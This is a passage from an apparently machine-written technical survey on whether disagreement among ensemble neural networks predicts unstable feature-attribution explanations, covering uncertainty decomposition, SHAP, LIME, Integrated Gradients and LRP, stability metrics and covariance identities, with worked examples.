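# Prediction variance and explanation stability: do uncertain models give unstable explanations?

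## What it means for a prediction or an explanation to vary

Prediction variance is the variance, across several neural networks trained for the same task, of the probability they assign to a class for one input. An explanation identifies what drove a prediction, such as pixels, words or table columns, and its stability is the degree to which it stays the same when something changes that should not matter much, such as the random seed of the training run. Both are measured for a single input, not for a classifier as a whole. Ten networks trained to recognise skin lesions may assign nearly the same probability for one photograph and widely different probabilities for the next, and the heat maps that explain their predictions may agree on some photographs and differ on others. Whether the predictions and the heat maps vary on the same photographs is partly an empirical question and partly a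 mathematical one.

If high prediction variance marked the inputs with unstable explanations, a hospital or a lender could use it to attach a warning to an explanation, or leave the explanation out, before computing it. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) points out that the usual tests of an explanation work only after someone has computed it, and take a lot of computation. LIME, a popular explanation method, needs between 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations of the network per input, while 10 to 100 are enough to estimate how much networks disagree. A disagreement score can therefore take about a hundredth of the computation that the explanation does. It matters just as much whether explanations are stable where networks agree, because if they aren't, low variance would falsely reassure readers.

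### Where the many networks come from

The simplest way to get many networks is to train an ensemble of them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes the members as sharing an architecture and a task but differing in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Some ensembles also train each member on a different random sample of the data. A random forest is already an ensemble because it averages many decision trees, so it provides a disagreement score without extra training.

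Training T networks takes T times the computation, so other methods draw their networks from a single training run. Dropout sets a random part of a network's activations to zero at every training step. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass of the same input has different activations set to zero. DropConnect does the same with weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The posterior, which is the distribution of the weights given the data, is too complicated to compute exactly, so methods such as Flipout approximate it with a Gaussian. Their loss penalises both poor predictions and departure from the distribution assumed at the start. Each draw of weights from the Gaussian gives one network. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*,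 compared separately trained networks, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect and Flipout.

Whatever the technique, the result is a list of T probabilities $p_1(x),\dots,p_T(x)$ for one input x and one class. Prediction variance is their ordinary variance:

$$\bar p(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(x),\qquad V(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_t(x)-\bar p(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

With more than two classes, one can add up the variances of all the class probabilities, as *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) does for ensembles that forecast El Niño. This sum equals how much averaging the members' predictions improves on their average Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

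### Disagreement, ambiguity and low confidence

Four imaginary ensembles of five networks show what prediction variance picks up and what it leaves out. The entropy column gives $-\bar p\log_2\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$, which peaks at 1 bit when the average is 0.5. (Attribution entropy, a measure of how widely an explanation spreads over the features, is a different quantity.)

| Outputs of the five networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of p(1 − p) | Prediction variance |
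|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.0875 | 0.04 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0 |

The average prediction doesn't show how much the networks disagree. Five networks that all output 0.5 have the same maximally uncertain average as the five whose outputs range from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the first five agree completely that the input could belong to either class. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast for any number of classes, between members that all favour no class and members that each confidently favour a different one.

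The usual names for these situations are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, like a smudged digit that half of all readers take for a 1 and half for a 7, and more data of the same sort does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge: the training set has left several answers open and different networks have settled on different ones. The law of total variance, which *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) traces in this use to work by Depeweg and colleagues in 2018, splits the total exactly. For a yes-or-no label it reads

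$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t}p_t(1-p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{V(x)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

For the scattered networks this gives 0.25 = 0.17 + 0.08, and for the unanimous 0.5s it gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. Entropy can be split in a similar way, with the epistemic part equal to the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the members' own entropies (here 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits for the scattered networks). *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) favours variances because the entropy version breaks some properties expected of an uncertainty measure. The paper also explains that a single network's output probability cannot express doubt about the choice of hypothesis, because training keeps one hypothesis and discards the others that might have fitted. The formulas are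 consistent with this, since epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input when T = 1, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes.

Low confidence means that the averaged probability is near 0.5, and either kind of uncertainty can cause it. Ensemble members can also disagree when confidence is high. The ensemble with one dissenting member has an average of 0.85 but still has half the variance of the widely scattered one. However, V(x) can never exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so an average of 0.99 caps the variance at 0.0099. This bound alone creates some correlation between prediction variance and confidence, so a study that finds unstable explanations where variance is high has to consider whether low confidence would have predicted them as well.

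There is also some doubt about how well disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns that ensemble members which converge to highly correlated solutions give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is wrong. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) gives a construction in which every training example comes from a region where the labels are coin flips, while the query lies in another region where a hidden bit fixes the label. The uncertainty is epistemic by the standard formula, but no amount of data from the first region reduces it, which contradicts a common textbook definition. A single example from the second region would reveal the bit. Young then proves that ensemble spread does not track this uncertainty. Depending on the training regime, the spread either shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty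 stays the same, or equals the noise from the random starting weights, scaled by a training setting.

This limits what we can conclude about the world from low prediction variance. It matters less for whether prediction variance and explanation stability are related, because we can measure both on the same set of networks, whatever we call the networks' disagreement. But the answer may depend on how those networks were produced.

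### How explanation methods produce their numbers

An attribution assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Here, $f(x)$ is the network's score for the class being explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents the main attribution methods in one notation.

The simplest attribution is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes with feature i. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Its known weakness is saturation, where a feature has pushed the score to a plateau and small further changes have almost no effect. The gradient can then be close to zero even though the feature contributed a great deal to the score.

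Integrated Gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions then sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. SmoothGrad aims to reduce the speckle in raw gradient maps. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results.

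SHAP borrows from game theory. It treats features as players who join a team in random order, and credits each feature with the average change in the prediction at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where N is the set of all d features and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in S are present. A network cannot run with missing features, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from a background set of other examples. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, evaluates a random selection of them and fits a weighted regression. For decision trees a faster algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes the values exactly.

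LIME also fits a regression. It generates thousands of altered copies of the input, records the network's prediction for each and weights the copies by their closeness to the original. It then fits a simple linear model to these predictions, and the model's coefficients are the explanation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, without needing altered copies. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, keeping the total the same at every layer.

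Each explanation method has settings that change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally between the two features if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives it all to the second feature if the baseline is (1, 0). Neither result is a mistake. The survey also cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A test of stability must therefore hold the method and its settings fixed, or it will measure the disagreement between methods.

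### Explainer noise, cross-model instability and input instability

With the method fixed, an explanation can still vary for three separate reasons, and the literature uses the word "stability" for all of them.

Explainer noise is the variation between explanations when the same method is rerun on the same network and input. LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad have it because they sample, while gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation have none once their settings are fixed. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, study only this source. When they reran LIME on 1,000 inputs, the noise levels had two peaks, with almost no noise for one group of inputs and a good deal for another, so explainer noise also varies from input to input. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution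 Separability*, reran each method 50 times per input and measured how far down the ranking neighbouring features remained distinguishable. On two of their four datasets, SHAP returned practically identical values every time.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found much more noise in the same method than Conti and colleagues did. On a credit dataset with 45,000 records, the most important feature differed between two runs on the same network in 42.9% of comparisons. This is probably because they drew a new background set of 100 examples for each run, although the models also differed from those of Conti and colleagues.

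Cross-model instability is the variation in an explanation between networks, whether members of an ensemble or draws of weights, when the input and explanation method stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) points out that averaging over inputs can hide this instability. Suppose a hospital retrains its model with a new seed and the average importance of each feature over all patients barely changes. The explanation for an individual patient may have changed far more, because averaging over patients cancels part of the variation. When seed and patient vary independently, the variance of the average across seeds is at most the average of the individual patients' variances.

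Input instability concerns one network and a small change to the input. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines it as the expected drift

$$\Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\bigl[d\bigl(\phi(x),\,\phi(x+\delta)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where δ is faint random noise and d a distance between explanations. A linear model $f(x)=w^{\top}x$ explained by its gradient has no drift at all, because the gradient is w everywhere. The same case shows how far apart the notions of stability lie. Take two linear models, one with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1), and the input (1, 1). Both output 1. Each has a perfectly stable explanation under input noise, and each puts all the weight on the feature that the other ignores.

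A result about "stability" is hard to interpret without knowing what changed between the explanations being compared. Mikriukov and colleagues relate disagreement among networks to input instability. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye measure how explanations vary across networks. Conti and colleagues and Madaan and colleagues measure explainer noise. In their survey of earlier work, Conti and colleagues also list another usage, in which an explanation is stable if adding more features to it leaves the prediction unchanged. This is closer to sufficiency than to variation.

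If someone explains each network in an ensemble once with LIME, the spread among the explanations mixes explainer noise with real differences between the networks. Hwang and colleagues compared the two by using separate random seeds for training and for the explainer. Differences between trained models were generally larger than explainer noise on their small datasets (392 and 988 records), and explainer noise was generally larger on their large ones (about 45,000 records). However, they could not control every random step inside KernelSHAP.

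They also sorted inputs by confidence. Predictions between 0.4 and 0.6 generally had noisier explanations, but on the large credit dataset, several model types gave noisier explanations for predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1. A confident prediction can therefore come with an unreliable SHAP explanation. The test compared the confidence of one trained model with the noise of its explainer, so it is not evidence about disagreement between networks.

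### Measures of stability

Let $\phi_j^{(t)}(x)$ be the attribution of feature j in network t. Explanation variance is the counterpart of prediction variance:

$$E_j(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\phi_j^{(t)}(x)-\bar\phi_j(x)\bigr)^2,$$

with $\bar\phi_j(x)$ the average over the networks. One can draw it as a second heat map or average it over features to get a single number per input. Its drawback is scale. Double all the attributions and the variance quadruples, though nothing about the relative importance of the features has changed. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye divide the spread by the average attribution for display, which helps except where the average is close to zero.

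Another test was whether the spread of the explanations grows when a network's weights are randomised layer by layer, which destroys what it has learned. The spread should grow if it measures uncertainty. On a tabular dataset of Californian house prices, it did so consistently only for ensembles. With Flipout it shrank, so the result again depends on how the networks are obtained.

Rank correlations avoid the problem of scale by comparing only the order of the features, usually by absolute attribution. Let $R_j$ and $\tilde R_j$ be the ranks of feature j in two explanations, and let C and D count the pairs of features that the two explanations put in the same order and in opposite orders. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are

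$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j (R_j-\tilde R_j)^2}{d(d^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Both equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. As an example, let two networks judge the same loan application.

| Feature | Attribution, network A | Rank | Attribution, network B | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt | −0.30 | 2 | −0.35 | 1 | 1 |
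| Savings | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| Age | 0.05 | 4 | 0.10 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Two of the six pairs of features, income–debt and savings–age, are in reversed order and the other four are not, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. The two explanations look moderately similar by ρ and rather dissimilar by τ. With only four features, a ρ of 0.6 is weak evidence of similarity, because five of the 24 possible orderings give 0.6 or more, so a random ordering would reach that value about one time in five. Neither coefficient depends on signs, so both values would be the same if network B had given debt +0.35, in the applicant's favour.

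Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common, so it covers only the features that a reader is likely to notice. In the loan example it is 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 and 2/3 for k = 3. Hwang and colleagues use the closely related Jaccard distance, which is one minus the ratio of shared features to features in either list. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a study of near-equally accurate networks from repeated training, takes the top 5, 10, 20 or 25% of features and compares only networks that predict the same class. Overlap rises with k by chance alone, since two random maps share on average a quarter of the features in their top 25%. Across these thresholds, however, new starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than a new order of the data or dropout did.

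Whether explanations appear unstable can depend on how they are compared. Hwang and colleagues compared reruns of SHAP by the straight-line distance between the attribution vectors, and practically none of the pairs differed by more than a randomised reference model would. When they measured the overlap of the top three features instead, up to 49% of the same pairs did. The attributions had changed little in size, but several were so close in value that a small shift reordered them.

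For images a ranking of pixels throws away position. A heat map that has moved one pixel to the left looks the same to a person and may share few top pixels with the original. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two maps A and B window by window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\underbrace{\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B+c_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1}}_{\text{brightness}}\times\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+c_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2}}_{\text{contrast and pattern}} .$$

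Here μ is the mean within a window, σ² the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the two maps, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominators away from zero. SSIM is 1 when the maps are identical and falls when they differ in overall brightness, contrast or the pattern of light and dark. Mikriukov and colleagues use it to compare heat maps before and after adding noise to the input, while Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye use it to compare heat maps before and after damaging the network, so equal SSIM values from the two studies would describe different kinds of stability.

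## How prediction variance and explanation variance are linked mathematically

Prediction variance and explanation variance are exactly related when the explanation method satisfies completeness, meaning that each network's attributions add up to its output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP values both satisfy completeness. For SHAP, the baseline output is the average output over the background set. Layer-wise relevance propagation is designed to satisfy a version without a baseline, usually called conservation, in which the attributions add up to the output itself.

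### From completeness to covariances

Let $f_t(x)$ be the output of network t for the input x, and let $g_t=f_t(x)-f_t(x')$ be the gap between this output and the output for the baseline $x'$. By completeness, $g_t=\sum_j\phi_j^{(t)}(x)$. The same equation holds for the averages over the networks, and subtracting it leaves

$$g_t-\bar g=\sum_j\bigl(\phi_j^{(t)}-\bar\phi_j\bigr).$$

Now square both sides and average over the T networks. The left side becomes the variance of the gap. On the right, squaring the sum multiplies every feature's deviation by every other feature's deviation, which gives

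$$\mathrm{Var}_t(g_t)=\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}=\sum_j E_j+2\sum_{i<j}C_{ij}.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the covariance across networks between the attributions of features i and j, and $C_{jj}$ is the explanation variance $E_j$. The variance of the gap is therefore the sum of all entries of the covariance matrix.

To see how much explanation variance this forces, split each attribution into the network's average attribution per feature, $g_t/d$, and a remainder $r_j^{(t)}$. Within each network the remainders add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish:

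$$\sum_j E_j=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(g_t)}{d}+\sum_j\mathrm{Var}_t\bigl(r_j^{(t)}\bigr)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(g_t)}{d}.$$

If the networks disagree about the gap, their explanations must differ by at least this much. Explanations can also differ when the predictions are equal, because the equation does not limit the remainders. Attributions can vary widely and still cancel in the sum.

The bound is weak for images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the summed explanation variance can be as small as 1/150,528 of the variance of the gap. Adding up the attributions within each of 50 regions gives a more useful bound, because completeness still holds for the region totals and d falls to 50.

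The first term on the right of the bound measures a shift that is the same for every feature and so doesn't change the order of the signed attributions. Any change in that order must come from the remainders, which prediction variance does not control.

### Three constructed networks

Three linear models, constructed for illustration, show both cases. Each outputs a weighted sum of four features. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0, 0), so each feature's attribution equals its weight and the gap equals the output.

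- A has weights (5, 1, 1, 1) and outputs 8.
- B has weights (1, 5, 1, 1) and outputs 8.
- C has weights (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and outputs 4.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction variance | 0 | 4 |
| Explanation variance of the four features | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1.5625, 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.0625 |
| Sum of the explanation variances | 8 | 1.75 |
| Lower bound on that sum | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the off-diagonal covariances | −8 | 2.25 |
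| Most important feature | changes from the first to the second | stays the same |

A and B give the same prediction but attribute it mainly to different features. The first feature's attribution is 2 above its average in A and 2 below it in B, while the second feature's is 2 below its average in A and 2 above it in B. Their covariance is therefore −4. This covariance appears twice in the matrix, so it cancels the two variances of 4. A and C give different predictions, but C's attributions are exactly half of A's, so the ranking of the features and each feature's share of the total are the same.

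If each feature's own explanation variance $E_i$ stays fixed, a more positive covariance $C_{ij}$ between two features' attributions makes the predictions less stable and the gap between the two features more stable. Across networks, the sum of the two attributions has variance $E_i+E_j+2C_{ij}$, and their difference has variance $E_i+E_j-2C_{ij}$. The sum contributes to the prediction, while the difference determines which feature ranks higher. For the first two features, the variance of the sum is 0 for A and B, and the variance of the difference is 16. For A and C, these variances are 2.25 and 1.

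Something like the case of A and B also occurs in trained networks. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, drew three sets of weights from a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network. All three correctly classified a voltage signal as a combination of flicker and sag (a temporary drop in voltage), with comparable predictive entropy. Their explanations differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both had driven the decision. The explanations came from occlusion, which blanks out a sliding window of the signal and measures how far the class probability falls. Occlusion lacks completeness, so the covariance identity does not apply exactly. The example is also a single signal chosen as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is.

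### Where the link weakens

The identity concerns the gap, and the baseline output also varies between networks:

$$\mathrm{Var}_t(g_t)=\mathrm{Var}_t\bigl(f_t(x)\bigr)+\mathrm{Var}_t\bigl(f_t(x')\bigr)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_t\bigl(f_t(x),f_t(x')\bigr).$$

Suppose several linear networks share the same weights but add different constants to their outputs. Their predictions differ, but Integrated Gradients gives them all the same explanation because the constants cancel when the output for the baseline is subtracted from the output for the input. High prediction variance therefore forces explanation variance only to the extent that the networks' predictions don't vary in the same way at the baseline. Networks that give the same output for a photograph but different outputs for the black image used as its baseline must produce different explanations for the photograph. This may well be common, since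 a photograph classifier's training data probably included no entirely black images.

Plain gradients lack completeness, so the lower bound fails for them. Networks that differ only by an added constant have identical gradients, however far apart their predictions are. Researchers can also construct classifiers with equal predictions but different gradients.

It also matters whether the attributions and the variance are computed for the same quantity. Classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If the outputs 8 and 4 of A and C are log-odds in a two-class problem, the probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.982. The variance of the scores is 4, but the variance of the probabilities is less than 0.0001. Comparing attributions of the score with the variance of the probability would therefore show clearly different attributions but almost no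 prediction variance. This mismatch is most severe for confident predictions.

### Attributing the disagreement to features

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, use the covariance matrix to find which features make the networks disagree. The prediction variance is a weighted sum of products $y_m y_{m'}$, where $y_m$ and $y_{m'}$ are the outputs of two ensemble members. They attribute each product to pairs of features by multiplying every attribution in one member's explanation by every attribution in the other's. Adding up the results with the same weights gives the covariance matrix C. If each member's attributions sum to its output, the entries of C sum to the prediction variance, which is the identity derived above with a baseline output of zero.

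Each diagonal entry of the explanations' covariance matrix is one feature's contribution to the prediction variance, and each off-diagonal entry is the contribution of a pair. For linear networks explained by weight times input, the entry for features i and j is $\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,w_j)\,x_ix_j$. A feature contributes on its own only if its value is not zero and its weight varies across the networks. When feature values are positive, a pair adds to the prediction variance if the two weights tend to be high in the same networks, and reduces it if one tends to be high where the other is low.

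The simpler approach is to take the gradient of the prediction variance and attribute the variance to the features with large gradients. A and B show why this can fail. Their prediction variance is $4(x_1-x_2)^2$, which is zero and has zero gradient at (1, 1, 1, 1). The second derivatives do reveal the disagreement. Multiplying half of each second derivative by the values of its two features gives 4 and 4 on the diagonal and −4 for the pair. Bley and colleagues prove that this relation holds generally for piecewise linear networks if the explanation is the gradient times the input.

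A matrix with a row and a column for every pixel is hard to read, so they consider two ways of reducing it to a heat map. One keeps only the diagonal. The other adds up each row, which splits each pair's contribution equally between its two features. For A and C the row sums are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to the prediction variance of 4, while the diagonal adds up to only 1.75. For A and B all the row sums are zero, so only the diagonal shows the disagreement.

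To compare the methods, Bley and colleagues trained ten networks on each of seven regression datasets and took the 100 test inputs with the highest prediction variance. They replaced features one at a time, starting with those an explanation ranked highest, and recorded how fast the variance fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better.

| What ranks the features | Average area, separately trained networks | Average area, Monte Carlo dropout |
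|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of the covariance matrix | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Row sums of the covariance matrix | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients of the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The first two rows use layer-wise relevance propagation for the individual explanations. The diagonal has the best average for both kinds of ensemble, but its lead over some alternatives is small. Sampled Shapley values beat it on one dataset with separately trained networks (0.357 against 0.375). Surprisingly, the diagonal does better than the row sums even though it leaves out the pairs. Bley and colleagues suggest that the pair terms are informative only close to the original input and become unreliable as more features are replaced.

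Since the diagonal consists of the explanation variances, these results link explanation variance to prediction variance within an input. The features whose attributions vary most across networks tend to be the ones that make the predictions differ. But the experiment used only inputs with high prediction variance, so it doesn't show whether inputs with low prediction variance have more stable explanations.

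In another experiment, they knew what caused the networks to disagree. They trained five networks to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, leaving out all images of people wearing glasses, and then trained a copy of the ensemble further on the missing images. Of the test images with glasses, they examined the 100 whose prediction variance fell most. The diagonal attributed much of the variance to the glasses before the further training and far less afterwards. They found the same result with hats. Because they selected the images by the fall in variance, the experiment shows that the method can locate this cause when it is present, but not how often unfamiliar objects cause disagreement.

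The pair terms helped Bley and colleagues study why ten networks in an ensemble disagreed when forecasting German electricity prices. During a storm in February 2020, the combination of high renewable production and low demand around midnight contributed strongly to the variance. From this, they identified the difference between demand and renewable production as a driver of the disagreement. Over the whole month, the variance was higher when this difference was small.

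In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers usually interpret the variance of an explanation as uncertainty about the explanation, whereas Bley and colleagues interpret it as a feature's contribution to uncertainty about the prediction. According to Schiller and colleagues, the two interpretations coincide only if the attributions are linear in the prediction and conserve it. They accept deterministic methods such as Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, but exclude LIME and versions of SHAP that rely on random sampling.

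Even for the methods they accept, the second reading fits the whole matrix better than its diagonal. Schiller and colleagues use only the diagonal. For A and B, this would attribute 4 units of uncertainty to each of two features, although the prediction variance is zero. Conservation can also fail in practice. Bley and colleagues' propagation rule treats each neuron's constant term, its bias, as an additional input. The rule then attributes part of the output to the biases, so the features' attributions no longer add up to the full output.

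### Explanations as a distribution

An ensemble or a handful of weight draws gives only a sample of the explanations that the training data allow. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, observed that a probability distribution over weights produces a distribution of explanations as well as a distribution of predictions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into a formal definition. Let $\tau_x(\theta)$ be the explanation of input x by a network with weights θ, and let q be the distribution of the weights. The probability that the explanation lies in some set A of possible explanations is then

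$$Q_x(A)=q\bigl(\{\theta:\tau_x(\theta)\in A\}\bigr).$$

Each sample from $Q_x$ is the explanation computed from one random draw of the weights. The definition also covers ensembles of separately trained models, because randomness in training makes their final weights random too.

Chen and colleagues apply the law of total variance to each feature when the explanation method is random, as LIME is. The total explanation variance equals the variance between the networks' average explanations plus the average variance within a network from the method's own randomness, or explainer noise. In their experiments they run LIME once per network, so they measure only the total. Explainer noise weakens the link with prediction variance because it adds to the explanation variance without changing any prediction.

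The number of networks limits how well one can know $Q_x$. If the distribution is continuous and all draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a feature's attribution in one further network falls between the smallest and largest values from S networks with probability (S − 1)/(S + 1). Chen and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks and 20 sampled networks, which give probabilities of 67% and 90%. These probabilities apply to a single feature, not to a whole heat map.

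Chen and colleagues also use a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast one quantity can change in response to another:

$$\|\tau_x(\theta)-\tau_x(\theta')\|\le L\,\|\theta-\theta'\|\quad\text{for all pairs }(\theta,\theta')\text{ in }G.$$

The left side is the distance between two explanations, and the right side is the distance between two sets of weights multiplied by a constant L. The condition applies only to pairs in a region G because explanations such as gradients can jump when a small change in the weights switches a neuron on or off. Chen and colleagues assume the condition holds in G rather than deriving it from the network's smoothness.

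They use it to bound the error from an approximate posterior. Let $P_x$ be the distribution of explanations under the exact posterior p and $Q_x$ the one under the approximation q. Their bound is

$$W_1(P_x,Q_x)\le L\int_G\|\theta-\theta'\|\,d\pi+D\,\pi(G^c).$$

$W_1$ is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. π is any way of pairing weights from p with weights from q, and D is the largest possible distance between two explanations. The last term penalizes pairs outside G. If the approximate posterior is close to the exact one in this sense, the approximate distribution of explanations is also close to the exact one.

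The bound therefore concerns the error in the distribution of weights, and prediction variance does not appear in it. If the Lipschitz condition holds for all pairs, it also limits the spread of explanations within one distribution, because the explanation variances then add up to at most L² times the summed variances of the weights. This limit depends on the spread of the weights, which is not the same as the spread of the predictions. In the constructed networks the attributions equal the weights, so the condition holds everywhere with L = 1. A and B are 5.7 apart in both weights and explanations but give the same prediction, while A and C are only 2.6 apart in both but give different predictions.

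Agreement between predictions guarantees stable explanations only if it extends beyond the original input. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* derives upper bounds on how much removal-based attributions can change when the model changes. A simple bound follows from the definition of SHAP. If two networks differ by at most ε on x and on every version of x with some features removed, then the effect of adding a feature to any set of other features differs by at most 2ε between the networks. A SHAP value is an average of these effects, so it also differs by at most 2ε. A and B fail this condition for any ε below 4, because A outputs 3 and B outputs 7 when the first feature is removed. An input with d features has $2^d$ such versions, so checking them all takes far more computation than measuring prediction variance on the original input alone.

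## Measuring the length of an explanation

The length of an explanation is the number of features it needs. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (*What Makes a Good Explanation?*, 2022) define the underlying property, compactness, as the mental effort an explanation requires of its reader, but they find that the formulas in use all measure some notion of size. If several networks rely on different features for the same input, an explanation that covers them all may have to list more features, even when each network's own explanation is short. Prediction variance could therefore be related to length as well as to stability.

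### What counts as a short explanation

A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values determine the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. If a network rejects every loan applicant with a certain income and debt, regardless of age and savings, then income and debt are a sufficient explanation of the rejection. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the question is how many can be left out.

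A sufficient explanation is subset-minimal if leaving out any one of its features would break the guarantee. It has minimum size if no sufficient explanation has fewer features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which features 2 and 3 suffice together but not separately, while feature 1 suffices alone. The pair is subset-minimal but twice as long as the shortest explanation. A prediction can also have several shortest explanations. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes a classifier of pairs of integers in which either integer alone explains the same prediction. Two explanations of equal length may therefore share no features, so length cannot replace a measure of stability.

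The strict guarantee fails if even one odd combination of the other features changes the class. A probabilistic sufficient explanation S only has to preserve the class with probability T or more:

$$\Pr_z\bigl[\,\text{class}(z)=\text{class}(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\,\bigr]\ge T .$$

Here z is a random input that has the same values as x for the features in S. The length now depends on T and on the distribution of z.

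Both definitions look only at the class. A set of features that lets the predicted probability fall from 0.99 to 0.51 passes, although a doctor would care about the difference. One can instead count the features needed to keep the loss within a tolerance ε:

$$K_\varepsilon(x)=\min\bigl\{|S| : \ell(x_S)-\ell(x)\le\varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

The loss $\ell(x_S)$ is computed after replacing every feature outside S with a baseline value. This count takes confidence into account, but it depends on the choice of baseline. Network A from the constructed example has weights (5, 1, 1, 1) and input (1, 1, 1, 1). If its output of 8 is treated as log-odds, the log loss is 0.0003. With a baseline of 0, keeping feature 1 alone gives an output of 5 and a loss of 0.007, so for a tolerance of 0.01 the length is 1. With a baseline of −1, keeping feature 1 alone gives an output of 2 and a loss of 0.13, and the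 length rises to 3.

Attribution entropy avoids removing features at all. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, compute each feature's share of the total absolute attribution and take the entropy of the shares:

$$p_j=\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k|\phi_k|},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j .$$

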